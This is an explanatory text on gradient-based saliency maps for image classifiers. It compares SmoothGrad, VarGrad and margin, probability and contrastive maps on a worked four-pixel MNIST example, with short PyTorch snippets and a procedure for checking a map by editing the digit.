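Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, that squares each gradient before averaging. A third method, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines it. For any pixel, a standard identity connects the three:

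mean of the squares = square of the mean + variance

If a pixel's derivative is +2 in one noisy copy and −2 in another, the plain average is 0, and SmoothGrad leaves the pixel dark. The mean of the squares is 4, so SmoothGrad-Squared makes it bright. If the derivative is +2 in both copies, the mean of the squares is again 4, so SmoothGrad-Squared cannot distinguish a pixel with a steady effect from one whose effect changes sign. VarGrad gives 0 for the steady pixel and 4 for the other.

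The effect of this on a whole map can be seen in the four-pixel network with two noisy copies of the image. The first is close to the original, and in the second the noise has erased the trace of ink at d. In the second copy h2 is inactive, so the gradient is (2, 2, 0, 0).

| Quantity | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the first copy | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient in the second copy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
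| Mean (SmoothGrad) | 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Square of the mean | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

VarGrad highlights only the left side, where the gradient changed between the copies. Pixels a and b disappear, even though the score is at least as sensitive to them in both copies.

In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018), Seo, Choe and colleagues went further and argued that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. They expanded the score as a Taylor series and found that VarGrad depends only on the noise level and on higher-order derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats their conclusion. The proof assumes a smooth score, but a ReLU network is not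 smooth. Away from its switches, all its higher-order derivatives are zero, so the series taken at the image would give a VarGrad map of zeros, which is wrong at c and d. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and reply that networks can approximate smooth functions closely.

Their main point holds without the series, though. Adding 5a to the score for 3 would raise a's derivative from 2 to 7 in every copy, but its variance would still be 0. Unlike a gradient map, a VarGrad map therefore shows where the sensitivity is unstable.

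Hooker and colleagues note that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad become the same method when the mean gradient is zero, and that the mean appeared to be small for many of their images. In their tests on photographs, squaring a single map brought only small gains. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both brought large gains.

The same name can also refer to different maps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad Squared as the square of the average gradient and cites Hooker and colleagues for it, but they average the squared gradients. For the pixel with derivatives +2 and −2, the first definition gives 0 and the second gives 4. Hooker and colleagues also report that the public code for SmoothGrad squared the gradients by default, although the SmoothGrad paper describes a plain average, so two maps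 labelled "SmoothGrad" could show different quantities. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) avoids the problem by listing the signed and squared variants of both the gradient and SmoothGrad as separate methods.

The same identity holds for averages over a data set. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a small network on data in which the output was X₁² − 0.5·X₂ plus a little noise, with a third input, X₃, that had no effect. The derivative of X₁² is 2X₁, which is positive for half the examples and negative for the rest. The mean derivative for X₁ was about 0 and the standard deviation about 2, so a plain average would have made the most influential input look irrelevant. The standard deviation for X₂ was close to 0 because its effect is the same everywhere. Their package reports the mean, the standard deviation and the root of the mean square separately,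 so users can tell these cases apart.

### From numbers to a picture

Smilkov and colleagues found that the mapping from values to colours has a large effect on the impression a map gives, even when the signed, absolute or squared values stay the same.

Signed maps are the easiest to get wrong. Many plotting programs show the lowest value as black and the highest as white. For (2, 2, −2, −1), this makes a and b white, c black and d dark grey. A pixel with a derivative of zero, such as one in an empty corner, would be medium grey and look more important than c. Llorente and colleagues raise this objection to showing raw gradients in a single picture. A two-sided colour scale avoids this problem if zero always gets the neutral colour. The scale must also extend equally far in both directions, or a derivative of −2 will look stronger or weaker than one of +2. Ancona and colleagues describe the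 usual convention for attribution maps, which uses red for features that contribute positively to the output and blue for those that suppress it.

Dividing each map by its largest value makes the maps (2, 2, 2, 1) and (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01) look identical, although the first map's score is a hundred times more sensitive than the second's. Printing the original largest value beside each picture shows the difference.

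Clipping at the 99th percentile, which Smilkov and colleagues also used, affects about 8 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. Suppose the largest magnitude is 20 and the 99th percentile is 2. Without clipping, a pixel with a derivative of 1 has 5% of full brightness in an absolute map and 0.25% in a squared one. Clipping raises these to 50% and 25%. Much more of the map becomes visible, but a pixel with a derivative of 20 looks the same as one with a derivative of 2. If only a handful of pixels drive the error, clipping hides how much larger their derivatives are than the rest.

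Some methods also multiply each derivative by the pixel's value before drawing the map. Smilkov and colleagues say that this tends to give simpler and sharper pictures, but that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. When the score is linear, each product is that pixel's contribution to it. For the four-pixel network the products are (2, 1.6, 0, −0.2), and adding the linear formula's constant of −1.9 gives the score of 1.5. A pixel with a value of 0 can never appear in such a map, however large its derivative. Pixel c disappears, and so would all the blank paper where the faint 8 is missing part of its left side.

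## Which class score to differentiate when the answer is wrong

Most of the maps so far have come from differentiating the score for 3, the class the network predicted. When the prediction is wrong, we can just as easily differentiate the true class's score, the margin between the two scores, a softmax probability or the training loss. Each gradient measures how sensitive a different quantity is to the pixels, so maps of the same image can disagree about which pixels matter.

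### Five outputs and their questions

The gradient of the predicted class's score shows which small pixel changes would raise or lower the score for 3. For the four-pixel network, this gradient is (2, 2, −2, −1). It doesn't show how those changes would affect the score for 8, even though the network predicts 3 only because 8 scored lower.

The gradient of the true class's score shows what would raise the score for 8. Units h1, h2 and h3 have weights 1, 3 and 1 in S_8, but h3 is inactive, so no gradient passes through it. The contributions from h1 and h2 add up to (1, 1, 6, 3), which makes c the brightest pixel. This map can mislead at b, where its value is positive. More ink there would raise the score for 8, but it would raise the score for 3 by twice as much and take the network further from the right answer.

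The margin avoids this problem because it contains both scores. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

∇(S_3 − S_8) = (2, 2, −2, −1) − (1, 1, 6, 3) = (1, 1, −8, −4)

This map shows which small changes would shift the balance between 3 and 8. The derivative is now largest at c, the missing stroke, where it is eight times as large as at a and b. The margin is 0.4, so the predicted rise in c needed to close it is 0.4/8 = 0.05. This raises h2 from 0.1 to 0.2 and brings both scores to 1.4. The prediction is exact because no unit switches on or off along the way. To close the margin alone, d would have to rise by 0.1, and a or b would have to fall by 0.4.

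Computing the margin map takes one backward pass, like any other gradient map. In the PyTorch code shown earlier, only the output changes:

```python
margin = scores[0, predicted] - scores[0, true]
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(margin, image)
```

Someone who already has both signed maps can subtract them instead, but this doesn't work with absolute maps. For example, subtracting the absolute map (1, 1, 6, 3) from (2, 2, 2, 1) gives (1, 1, −4, −2), which halves the values on the left side.

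A softmax probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so the gradient of p_3 shows which changes to the image would make the network more or less confident in 3 relative to all the other classes together. The training loss for a classifier is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the true class. Its gradient shows which changes to the image would increase that loss.

If 3 and 8 are the only classes, the four-pixel network gives p_3 = 0.599 and p_8 = 0.401, and the five maps are:

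| Output | Gradient (a, b, c, d) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| S_3, predicted class | (2, 2, −2, −1) | What would raise the score for 3? |
| S_8, true class | (1, 1, 6, 3) | What would raise the score for 8? |
| S_3 − S_8, margin | (1, 1, −8, −4) | What would favour 3 over 8? |
| p_3, probability | (0.24, 0.24, −1.92, −0.96) | What would make 3 more probable? |
| −log p_8, loss | (0.60, 0.60, −4.79, −2.39) | What would make the error worse? |

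The last three maps have the same proportions, so they would look identical if each were divided by its largest value. This always happens with two classes because of the softmax formula.

### What softmax does to the gradient

Softmax gives class c the probability e^(S_c) divided by the sum of e^(S_j) over all classes j. Taking logarithms makes this easier to differentiate:

log p_c = S_c − log Σ e^(S_j)

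The derivative of the last term with respect to any one score S_j is e^(S_j) divided by the whole sum, which is p_j. By the chain rule,

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ p_j ∇S_j

The gradient of log p_c is also the gradient of p_c divided by p_c. Multiplying both sides by p_c gives

∇p_c = p_c (∇S_c − Σ p_j ∇S_j)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the score gradients. A pixel therefore affects p_c only if it changes the score for c by more or less than this average. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same result and point out that a pixel which raises every score equally has no effect on any probability, even if the derivative of each score with respect to that pixel is large.

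With only the classes 3 and 8, the bracket becomes ∇S_3 − p_3∇S_3 − p_8∇S_8. Since 1 − p_3 = p_8, this simplifies to

∇p_3 = p_3 · p_8 · (∇S_3 − ∇S_8)

The gradient of the probability is the margin gradient multiplied by p_3·p_8, here 0.240. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the classes tie and shrinks as the network becomes more confident. It is about 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Dividing each map by its largest value hides the shrinkage, but on a common scale the map of a confident error would look almost black. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, but they suggest raw scores for methods affected by these vanishing gradients. Using the margin avoids this trade-off because it compares the classes without the shrinking factor.

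The gradient of the loss is −∇log p_8, which with two classes equals p_3 times the margin gradient. For a confident error, p_3 is close to 1, so the loss map is almost the same as the margin map. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that loss gradients are close to zero for highly confident samples, so noise can easily outweigh them. This warning applies to confident correct answers, or to a loss computed with the predicted label instead of the true one.

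With more than two classes, the three maps no longer match exactly. The gradient of the probability can be written as

∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) (∇S_c − Σ α_s ∇S_s)

where the sum now runs over every class s except c, and α_s is the share of class s in the probability left over for the rivals. For the faint 8 from the introduction, class 8 gets about 90% of the weight among the rivals of 3, so the map of p_3 would be close to the margin map.

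The match depends on the true class having the second-highest score. If the scores for 5 and 8 were swapped, the image would still be an 8 that the network labels 3, but the map of p_3 would mostly contrast 3 with 5. Only the margin between the predicted and true classes always compares the two classes involved in the error, and computing it requires the true label.

### Raw scores or probabilities

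Simonyan and colleagues gave a reason for using raw scores in a different task, generating artificial images that would score as highly as possible for one class. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted it to raise the chosen class's own score. They also tried maximising the probability, but found the resulting images less striking. Their saliency maps use the raw score too, but they gave no separate reason for this.

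The reason makes sense for a picture of a typical goose but is much less convincing for an error, because the other classes are part of what needs explaining. If ink at c lowers the probability of 3 mainly by raising the score for 8, someone investigating the mistake would want to know that.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, favor using probabilities. They argue that a higher score for one class doesn't settle the classification, because the other scores may rise too. They derive the weights α_s above and call the result a "weighted contrast". They compare it with the plain score gradient, with a "mean contrast" that subtracts the average of the other classes' gradients, and with a "max contrast" that subtracts only the gradient of the highest-scoring other class.

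Their main test on pixels used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks. They raised or lowered every pixel slightly according to the sign of its value in a map, then recorded the target class's raw score, its probability and the network's accuracy. Changes based on the weighted-contrast map raised probability and accuracy the most. Changes in the raw score did not match changes in probability or accuracy.

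The four-pixel network shows how this can happen. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.01. Following the map of S_8 means adding ink at b, c and d, since a is already at its maximum. This raises the score for 8 by 0.10 and lowers the margin by 0.11. Following the margin map means removing ink at a and b and adding it at c and d. This raises the score for 8 by only 0.07 but lowers the margin by 0.14.

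Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code. The weighted and max contrasts again raised probability and accuracy, while the plain and mean versions raised the score. They also found mistakes in the published equations and learned from Wang and Wang that the perturbation limit had been three times the reported one. The replication makes the result more trustworthy, but the result largely follows from the definitions, since small steps along an output's gradient are bound to raise that output. The experiment also shows that the choice of output makes a practical difference in large networks.

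Wang and Wang's opening example is a misclassification. A network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for albatross. They used Grad-CAM, the hidden-layer method mentioned earlier, and the ordinary version highlighted the bird for both classes. Blurring the pixels with negative values in the albatross map should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they instead blurred the negative pixels in the weighted contrast map, the probability rose to 0.835, which corrected the answer. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, and the map is much coarser than a pixel gradient.

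Their wider tests support the same conclusion. On bird photographs where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, they kept only the regions that a map marked as favouring that class and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the weighted contrast. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test, it rose from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759, respectively. They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, probably because the original paper did not describe how the maps were drawn.

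Raw scores have an advantage when the aim is to locate the object. Wang and Wang concluded that maps of scores localise better, while maps of probabilities bring out the contrast between classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also reports stronger localisation with scores for gradient-based methods, whose results varied considerably with the choice of output. This is plausible because features shared by several classes help to locate an object but largely cancel when the classes are compared. A score map can therefore outline an albatross well but reveal little about why the network classified it as a fulmar.

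### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret raise a more basic objection to score gradients. Adding any function g of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score by ∇g. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same for every image, as do the predictions and the loss.

Adding 5d to both scores of the four-pixel network has this effect:

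| Quantity | Before | After adding 5d |
|---|---|---|
| S_3 and S_8 | 1.5 and 1.1 | 2.5 and 2.1 |
| p_3 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Gradient of S_3 | (2, 2, −2, −1) | (2, 2, −2, 4) |
| Gradient of S_8 | (1, 1, 6, 3) | (1, 1, 6, 8) |
| Gradient of the margin | (1, 1, −8, −4) | (1, 1, −8, −4) |

In the absolute map for 3, pixel d goes from the dimmest to the brightest, and the sign of its gradient also changes. More ink at d still favours 8, but someone reading the new map would conclude that the trace of ink there supports the answer 3.

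*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows the same effect in a trained photograph classifier. Grad-CAM maps of raw scores changed completely, while maps of probabilities stayed the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual score gradients are "meaningless on their own" and that practitioners should avoid tools based on them. Their argument is sound for questions about how the network decides between two classes. Two networks can give identical probabilities for every possible image and still have different maps for 3, so the map depends on more than how the network classifies. But the map still describes how sensitive the score for 3 is to the input. In the altered network, that score does rise by 0.04 when d rises by 0.01.

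It also doesn't show that ordinary networks contain a large added function. Nobody adds 5d during normal training. But the loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does nothing to remove such a function either. Even the original four-pixel network has a shared part. The average of its two score gradients is (1.5, 1.5, 2, 1), and the gradient of S_3 is this average plus half the margin gradient:

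(2, 2, −2, −1) = (1.5, 1.5, 2, 1) + (0.5, 0.5, −4, −2)

At c, the shared part, 2, cancels half of the −4 that affects the choice between 3 and 8. So c looks no brighter than a or b in the absolute map for 3, although it affects the margin eight times as much.

Score gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of the class, so the score's gradient shows what would make the image more typical. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to match the distribution of the images more closely and another to match it less closely. The networks with the closer match gave clearer maps that were better at identifying unimportant pixels. These maps also identified the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary network better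 than that network's own gradients did. This supports their suggestion and casts doubt on judging a network's map by how sensible it looks.

Adding the same function to every class score does not change the margin, the probabilities or the loss. However, adding 0.001·sin(10,000d) to S_3 alone could change the margin's derivative at d by as much as 10, while moving the margin itself by at most 0.001. Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar oscillation to show that two networks with nearly equal losses can have very different loss gradients.

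### Contrastive maps

A contrastive map explains why a model predicted one class rather than another. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) showed the need for such maps with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. An existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted both animals whether it was explaining "zebra" or "elephant", while a contrastive version highlighted only the animal in question. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) used gradients to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?" without changing the image.

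Later methods differ mainly in what they subtract. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, subtract a summary of all the other scores from the chosen class's score before computing a Grad-CAM map. They recommend the mean for networks with many classes, partly because it reproduces ordinary Grad-CAM maps on normal networks while resisting deliberate manipulation. That similarity is a drawback for explaining an error. The mean gives the true class only a ninth of the weight with ten digits, and about a thousandth with 1,000 classes. Wang and Wang had already found that mean contrast maps of 200 bird species were almost the same as ordinary ones.

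Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of the true class's probability equals the negative sum of the other probabilities' gradients. Piland and colleagues also write that this holds for the class scores, but the score gradients of the four-pixel network, (2, 2, −2, −1) and (1, 1, 6, 3), add up to (3, 3, 4, 2) instead of zero.

*CASE* (2025) instead averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that lies along this average. It does this on a hidden layer, but the same operation can be applied to the pixels of the four-pixel network. Removing the part of the gradient of S_3 that lies along the gradient of S_8 leaves about (2.2, 2.2, −0.6, −0.3). The left side of the 8 nearly disappears, although it decides between the two classes, because the two gradients point in opposite directions there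 and the projection removes opposition as well as agreement. A method can therefore be contrastive, in that it isolates what is unique to one class, without explaining why that class beat another.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use the margin, partly because it suits misclassified images. They divide it among "concepts", recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from a late layer of the network. They then split each concept's share into its effects on the two scores. Their network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and for that pair several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects on the margin partly cancelled. It confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and there more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

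The same split is useful for a pixel gradient. In the four-pixel network, the margin's derivative at a is 2 − 1 = 1, because ink there raises both scores and half of its effect on the score for 3 cancels. At c it is −2 − 6 = −8, because ink there lowers the score for 3 and raises the score for 8. Most of the effect at c comes from the true class's score, which a map of the predicted class alone leaves out. These pixel values measure only the margin's sensitivity, whereas Visser and colleagues measure contributions to the margin by adding up gradients along a path from an input with no concepts.

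Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that a map is ambiguous unless its question is stated, since "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps. They tested maps for the second kind of question by blacking out the highlighted pixels and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities. These maps scored lower than maps for questions about whole groups of classes, such as "Why car and not truck?", and they concluded that single classes are harder to tell apart. The comparison is weak because the two sets of scores come from different formulas. They also left the plain gradient out of their tests and treated the network's top prediction as the correct class, so they did not examine misclassified images separately.

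## Reading the map of a single digit

Which output is differentiated determines what a saliency map measures, but a person still has to interpret what the map shows about the digit.

### Twos and eights from the mail

In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine to separate 2s from 8s, using USPS digit images of 256 pixels each. This type of classifier places a boundary between classes by comparing new images with training examples. It made no errors on its training set of 47 twos and 53 eights, and misclassified 5% of another 100 digits.

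A support vector machine gives a label but no probability, so Baehrens and colleagues built an imitation of it, called a Parzen window classifier, and took their gradients from that. The imitation gives each training digit x_i a weight that shrinks with its distance from the image x:

k_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

The probability of "eight" is the eights' share of the total weight. With the width σ chosen to make the two classifiers agree as often as possible, they still disagreed on 2% of the test digits.

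For a digit labelled "two", the map is the gradient of the probability of "eight". Their formula for it simplifies to

gradient = (p_two · p_eight / σ²) · (m_eight − m_two)

Here m_eight and m_two are weighted averages of the training eights and twos, with the most weight on the digits most similar to x. The map is therefore an average eight minus an average two, so it will look like pen strokes. These maps are easier to read than most because the gradient of a neural network doesn't have to look like pen strokes.

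Beside each map they printed the original digit and a row of artificial digits, made by moving in equal steps along the gradient. They computed the gradient only once, at the original image. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* describes computing a new gradient after every step instead, which works better for changing the label but is a worse check of what the first map showed.

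In one of the twos, the map highlighted lines that would complete an eight. When those lines were added, the classifier labeled the digit an eight, and Baehrens and colleagues concluded that it had originally been classified as a two because the lines were missing. Other twos needed some ink removed as well as added to become eights, and their maps marked the ink to remove with the opposite sign. One training example labeled "two" was actually a dash, included by mistake. Its map showed just as clearly which parts to add and remove, but you can only tell that the label is wrong by looking at the image itself.

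The steps did not always reach the other class. Some eights stayed eights, probably because they lay deep among the other eights. On the test digits, the maps were less pronounced, and for several twos the steps did not lead directly to an eight.

The classifier got all the digits in these figures right, so the experiment is evidence about how to read a map but provides little evidence about errors. Baehrens and colleagues point out that their definition also covers wrong labels, and with only two classes the map of a misread eight would even point towards "eight". But the imitation is least reliable near the boundary, where errors and disagreements between similar classifiers both tend to lie. If the two disputed test digits were among the five errors, their maps would come from an imitation that had classified them correctly.

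### A 5 that looks like an 8

Even in tutorials, it is hard to find a published gradient map of the class score for a misread MNIST digit that comes with details of the network and its scores. The closest case is in *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018). Its convolutional network read 99.05% of clean test digits correctly, but only 40.45% after a random 25% of the pixels in each image were flipped.

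They grouped images that produced similar activity inside the network and examined three groups of 5s that the network mostly classified as 8s. Their maps show the gradients of individual hidden units instead of class scores. For each group, they chose the five units whose activity differed most from their activity in a group of correctly classified 5s. Some of these units seemed to detect features of a 5, and others features of a 3 or an 8.

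Noise that closed a loop in the written 5 tended to be bright in these maps, which makes sense because closing the loops of a 5 turns it into an 8. Many of the other maps were blank, because an inactive ReLU unit has a gradient of zero. In one group, the map of a unit that seemed to detect 5s was blank for 92% of the images, while the map of a unit associated with 3s was never blank. So it seems that the noise supplied features of the wrong digit, which show up as bright pixels, and that the network also failed to detect features of the right digit, which shows up only as blank maps.

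This account of the errors is plausible, but it rests on looking at the maps. Carlsson and colleagues do not report removing the loop-closing noise to see whether the network then classified the image as a 5. Flipping a quarter of the pixels is also much harsher than any change found in an ordinary faint 8.

### Strokes, edges and blank paper

According to a tutorial by numericjungle (2026), maps from a well-trained MNIST classifier should light up on the ink, especially on strokes that distinguish the digit from its closest rival, such as the loop of a 9 that might otherwise be a 4. If the blank background is bright too, numericjungle suspects poor training. The tutorial's maps are made by hiding patches of the image. If patches are hidden by painting them black, blank areas cannot light up, because they are already black. A gradient map also measures the effect of adding ink, so a bright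 blank area can be what an investigator is looking for. In a 4 misread as a 9, for example, the gap at the top may be bright because the network is sensitive to whether it is closed.

What a bright pixel means depends on its sign and on whether it already has ink, since a fully inked pixel can only get darker on the screen and a blank one can only get brighter. For the margin between the predicted and true classes, there are four cases:

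| Pixel | Sign in the margin map | Possible change | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inked | positive | removing ink lowers the margin | this ink favours the wrong answer |
| Inked | negative | removing ink raises the margin | this ink favours the right answer |
| Blank | positive | adding ink raises the margin | ink here would make the error worse |
| Blank | negative | adding ink lowers the margin | a stroke may be missing here |

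In the four-pixel network, pixels a and b belong to the first row and pixel c belongs to the last. Pixel d has a little ink and a negative sign, so its ink favours 8, and more ink would favour 8 further.

The grey pixels at the borders of MNIST strokes can gain or lose ink. Suppose a vertical stroke moves slightly right, so its left edge loses ink and its right edge gains the same amount. If the derivatives are −1 on the left edge and +1 on the right, both changes raise the score, so the score depends on the stroke's position. If both derivatives are +1, the effects of the move cancel, but a thicker stroke would raise the score. An absolute map shows two bright edges in both cases.

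Bright patches on blank paper can come from untrained weights rather than missing strokes. In a fully connected first layer, a blank pixel stored as 0 gives its weights no training gradient. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights. The map may then show speckles in the corners that have nothing to do with digits. A speck of dirt there would change the score, but that doesn't explain why a clean 8 became a 3. Convolutional layers avoid this problem because they reuse the same weights across the image. A missing stroke should appear as a connected run of pixels with the same sign, along a path that a pen could have taken.

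### Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. For the class 3 score in the four-pixel network, this gave (2, 1.6, 0, −0.2). The entry for pixel c is 0 whatever its derivative, because the pixel is blank.

Montavon and colleagues derive this product from a Taylor expansion. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling every pixel by the same positive number scales the score by that number, so the products add up exactly to the score. With biases, as in the four-pixel network, the sum differs from the score by a constant. A pixel gets a large product only if it is present in the image and the network responds to it.

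The two maps correspond to the two questions that Montavon and colleagues distinguish. The product map shows what makes this image a 3, and its values are large at the strokes a and b. The gradient map shows what would make the image more or less a 3, and there c matters as much as a or b. Someone investigating the error needs the gradient map at least as much as the product map, because the missing ink at c is the best candidate for why the network chose 3 over 8. Multiplying the margin map by the pixel values doesn't help, because the result, (1, 0.8, 0, −0.8), is still 0 at c even though the margin is more sensitive to c than to any other pixel.

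Pixel c vanishes only because this program stores blank paper as 0. If it stored ink as 0 and paper as 1, and the network were adjusted to match, the pixel values would be (0, 0.2, 1, 0.8) and the gradient (−2, −2, 2, 1). The products would be (0, −0.4, 2, 0.8). Blank pixel c would then have the largest product and the dark stroke at a would disappear, though the digit and its score would be unchanged.

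A contribution is therefore relative to a reference image. Multiplying by the pixel's value compares the digit with an image of zeros, which is blank if ink is stored as 1 and solid ink if ink is stored as 0. A more useful reference for this error is the same digit with c and d fully inked. Multiplying each derivative by the difference from that reference gives −2 × (0 − 1) = 2 for c and −1 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.8 for d. Compared with a complete 8, the missing ink adds 2.8 to the score for 3. Running the network on the complete digit confirms this, giving a score for 3 of −1.3 instead of 1.5.

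The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a stroke is responsible for the wrong answer but is dark in the gradient map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, a stroke may be so heavily inked that a little more or less ink doesn't change the output.

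### Checking a reading by editing the digit

A map that looks sensible can still mislead. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of a handwritten 0. One used integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. The other, made by removing one pixel at a time, was more scattered. The integrated gradients map seemed to show that the empty middle was a clue for "zero". But when they set pixels to zero in the order given by each map, the pixels from the more scattered map had the larger effect at first. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, mapped how the internal layers of a photograph classifier respond to small pixel changes. They found the patterns interesting but said they could not draw many firm conclusions from them.

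Where blank paper is stored as 0, setting pixels to zero cannot test a missing stroke, because the pixels are already 0. The test has to add ink. For one misread digit, the whole check might go like this:

1. Record all the class scores and the margin, and save the image exactly as the network receives it.
2. Draw signed maps for the predicted class, the true class and the margin, all on the same colour scale.
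3. Write down a hypothesis about a particular stroke, such as "darkening the left side will turn the answer into 8", before changing anything.
4. Multiply the margin's derivatives by the planned pixel changes and add up the products, which gives the change that the map predicts.
5. Edit the stroke, run the network again and record both scores.
6. Make edits of the same size in other places and compare the results.

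Step 2 calls for signed maps of both classes because, as Llorente and colleagues found, taking the sign and the other classes into account makes it clearer what altering a pixel should do. With the image and margin gradient from the earlier code, steps 4 and 5 take a few lines:

```python
stroke = torch.zeros_like(image)
stroke[0, 0, 8:14, 9] = 0.9        # ink to add on the left side
with torch.no_grad():
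    edited = (image + stroke).clamp(0, 1)
    forecast = margin + (grad * (edited - image)).sum()
    s = net(edited)[0]
    new_margin = s[predicted] - s[true]
```

The variable *predicted* keeps the original wrong class even if the model's answer changes. The clamp keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so an edit that overlaps existing ink adds less than planned. For a fair comparison, the other edits should have a similar shape and add or remove the same total amount of ink after clamping.

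In the four-pixel network, the hypothesis is that ink at c would correct the answer. The map predicts that adding 0.1 there will lower the margin by 0.8. Here is what happens, along with two edits of the same size elsewhere:

| Edit | S_3 | S_8 | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Add 0.1 at c | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 8 |
| Add 0.1 at b | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Remove 0.1 at a | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3 |

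The margin falls by exactly the predicted amount, and neither of the other edits changes the answer. The table also shows why it is useful to record both scores. Adding ink at c and removing ink at a both lower the score for 3 to 1.3, but only the edit at c raises the score for 8.

A real digit will rarely follow the prediction so closely. If the answer changes but the margin moves by a very different amount than predicted, the hypothesis about the stroke may still be right, but the evidence for it is the edit, and the map only suggested it. If an equally large stroke on the other side of the digit also changes the answer from 3 to 8, the left side isn't special, and the network's answer may simply be easy to change.

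*Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) uses the same kind of comparison for a network's weights. It identifies weights that seem responsible for an error and turns them off. It reports that this improved the predictions more than turning off the same number of weights chosen at random or ranked lowest by its method. For a digit, the equivalent would be to place some comparison strokes at random and others where the margin map is close to zero.

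The same work found that when the bright pixels were concentrated on the object, masking them lowered the network's confidence in the correct class. Erasing the dark curves of the faint 8 could likewise remove evidence for both 8 and 3, so a fall in either score would be hard to interpret.

A successful edit shows that one change was enough to correct the answer, but other changes may also be enough. In the four-pixel network, erasing half the ink at a also turns the answer into 8, with scores of 0.5 for 3 and 0.6 for 8. So "the network answered 3 because the left side was faint" is a fair summary only if it means that a darker left side would have changed the answer. A person would probably prefer this explanation to the one about the ink at a because they know that a complete 8 has ink at both a and c, which neither the map nor the edit shows.

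### Beyond the one image

Even a well-tested reading of one digit doesn't show how the network generally behaves. Carlsson and colleagues examined three groups of noisy 5s. The network leaned towards 8 in all three, but its internal behaviour differed between them. The same 5-detecting unit had blank maps for 61%, 92% and 84% of the images in the first, second and third groups, and the network still gave the right answer a significant probability only in the first. They found 39 such groups of errors across all the digits. *Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the study, argues that treating different types of error separately often improves a model more than working from one overall measure of error. Finding out whether a network generally misses faint left sides would require repeating the same edit on many 8s, including some that it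 reads correctly.

The map also does not show what went wrong in training. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a toy data set containing two outliers, points that lie among examples of the other class. A single outlier deformed the classifier around it, which changed the gradients. The gradients were still correct for the deformed classifier, but they did not identify the outlier as the cause. The mislabelled dash in the USPS data could have a similar effect on digits that resemble it.

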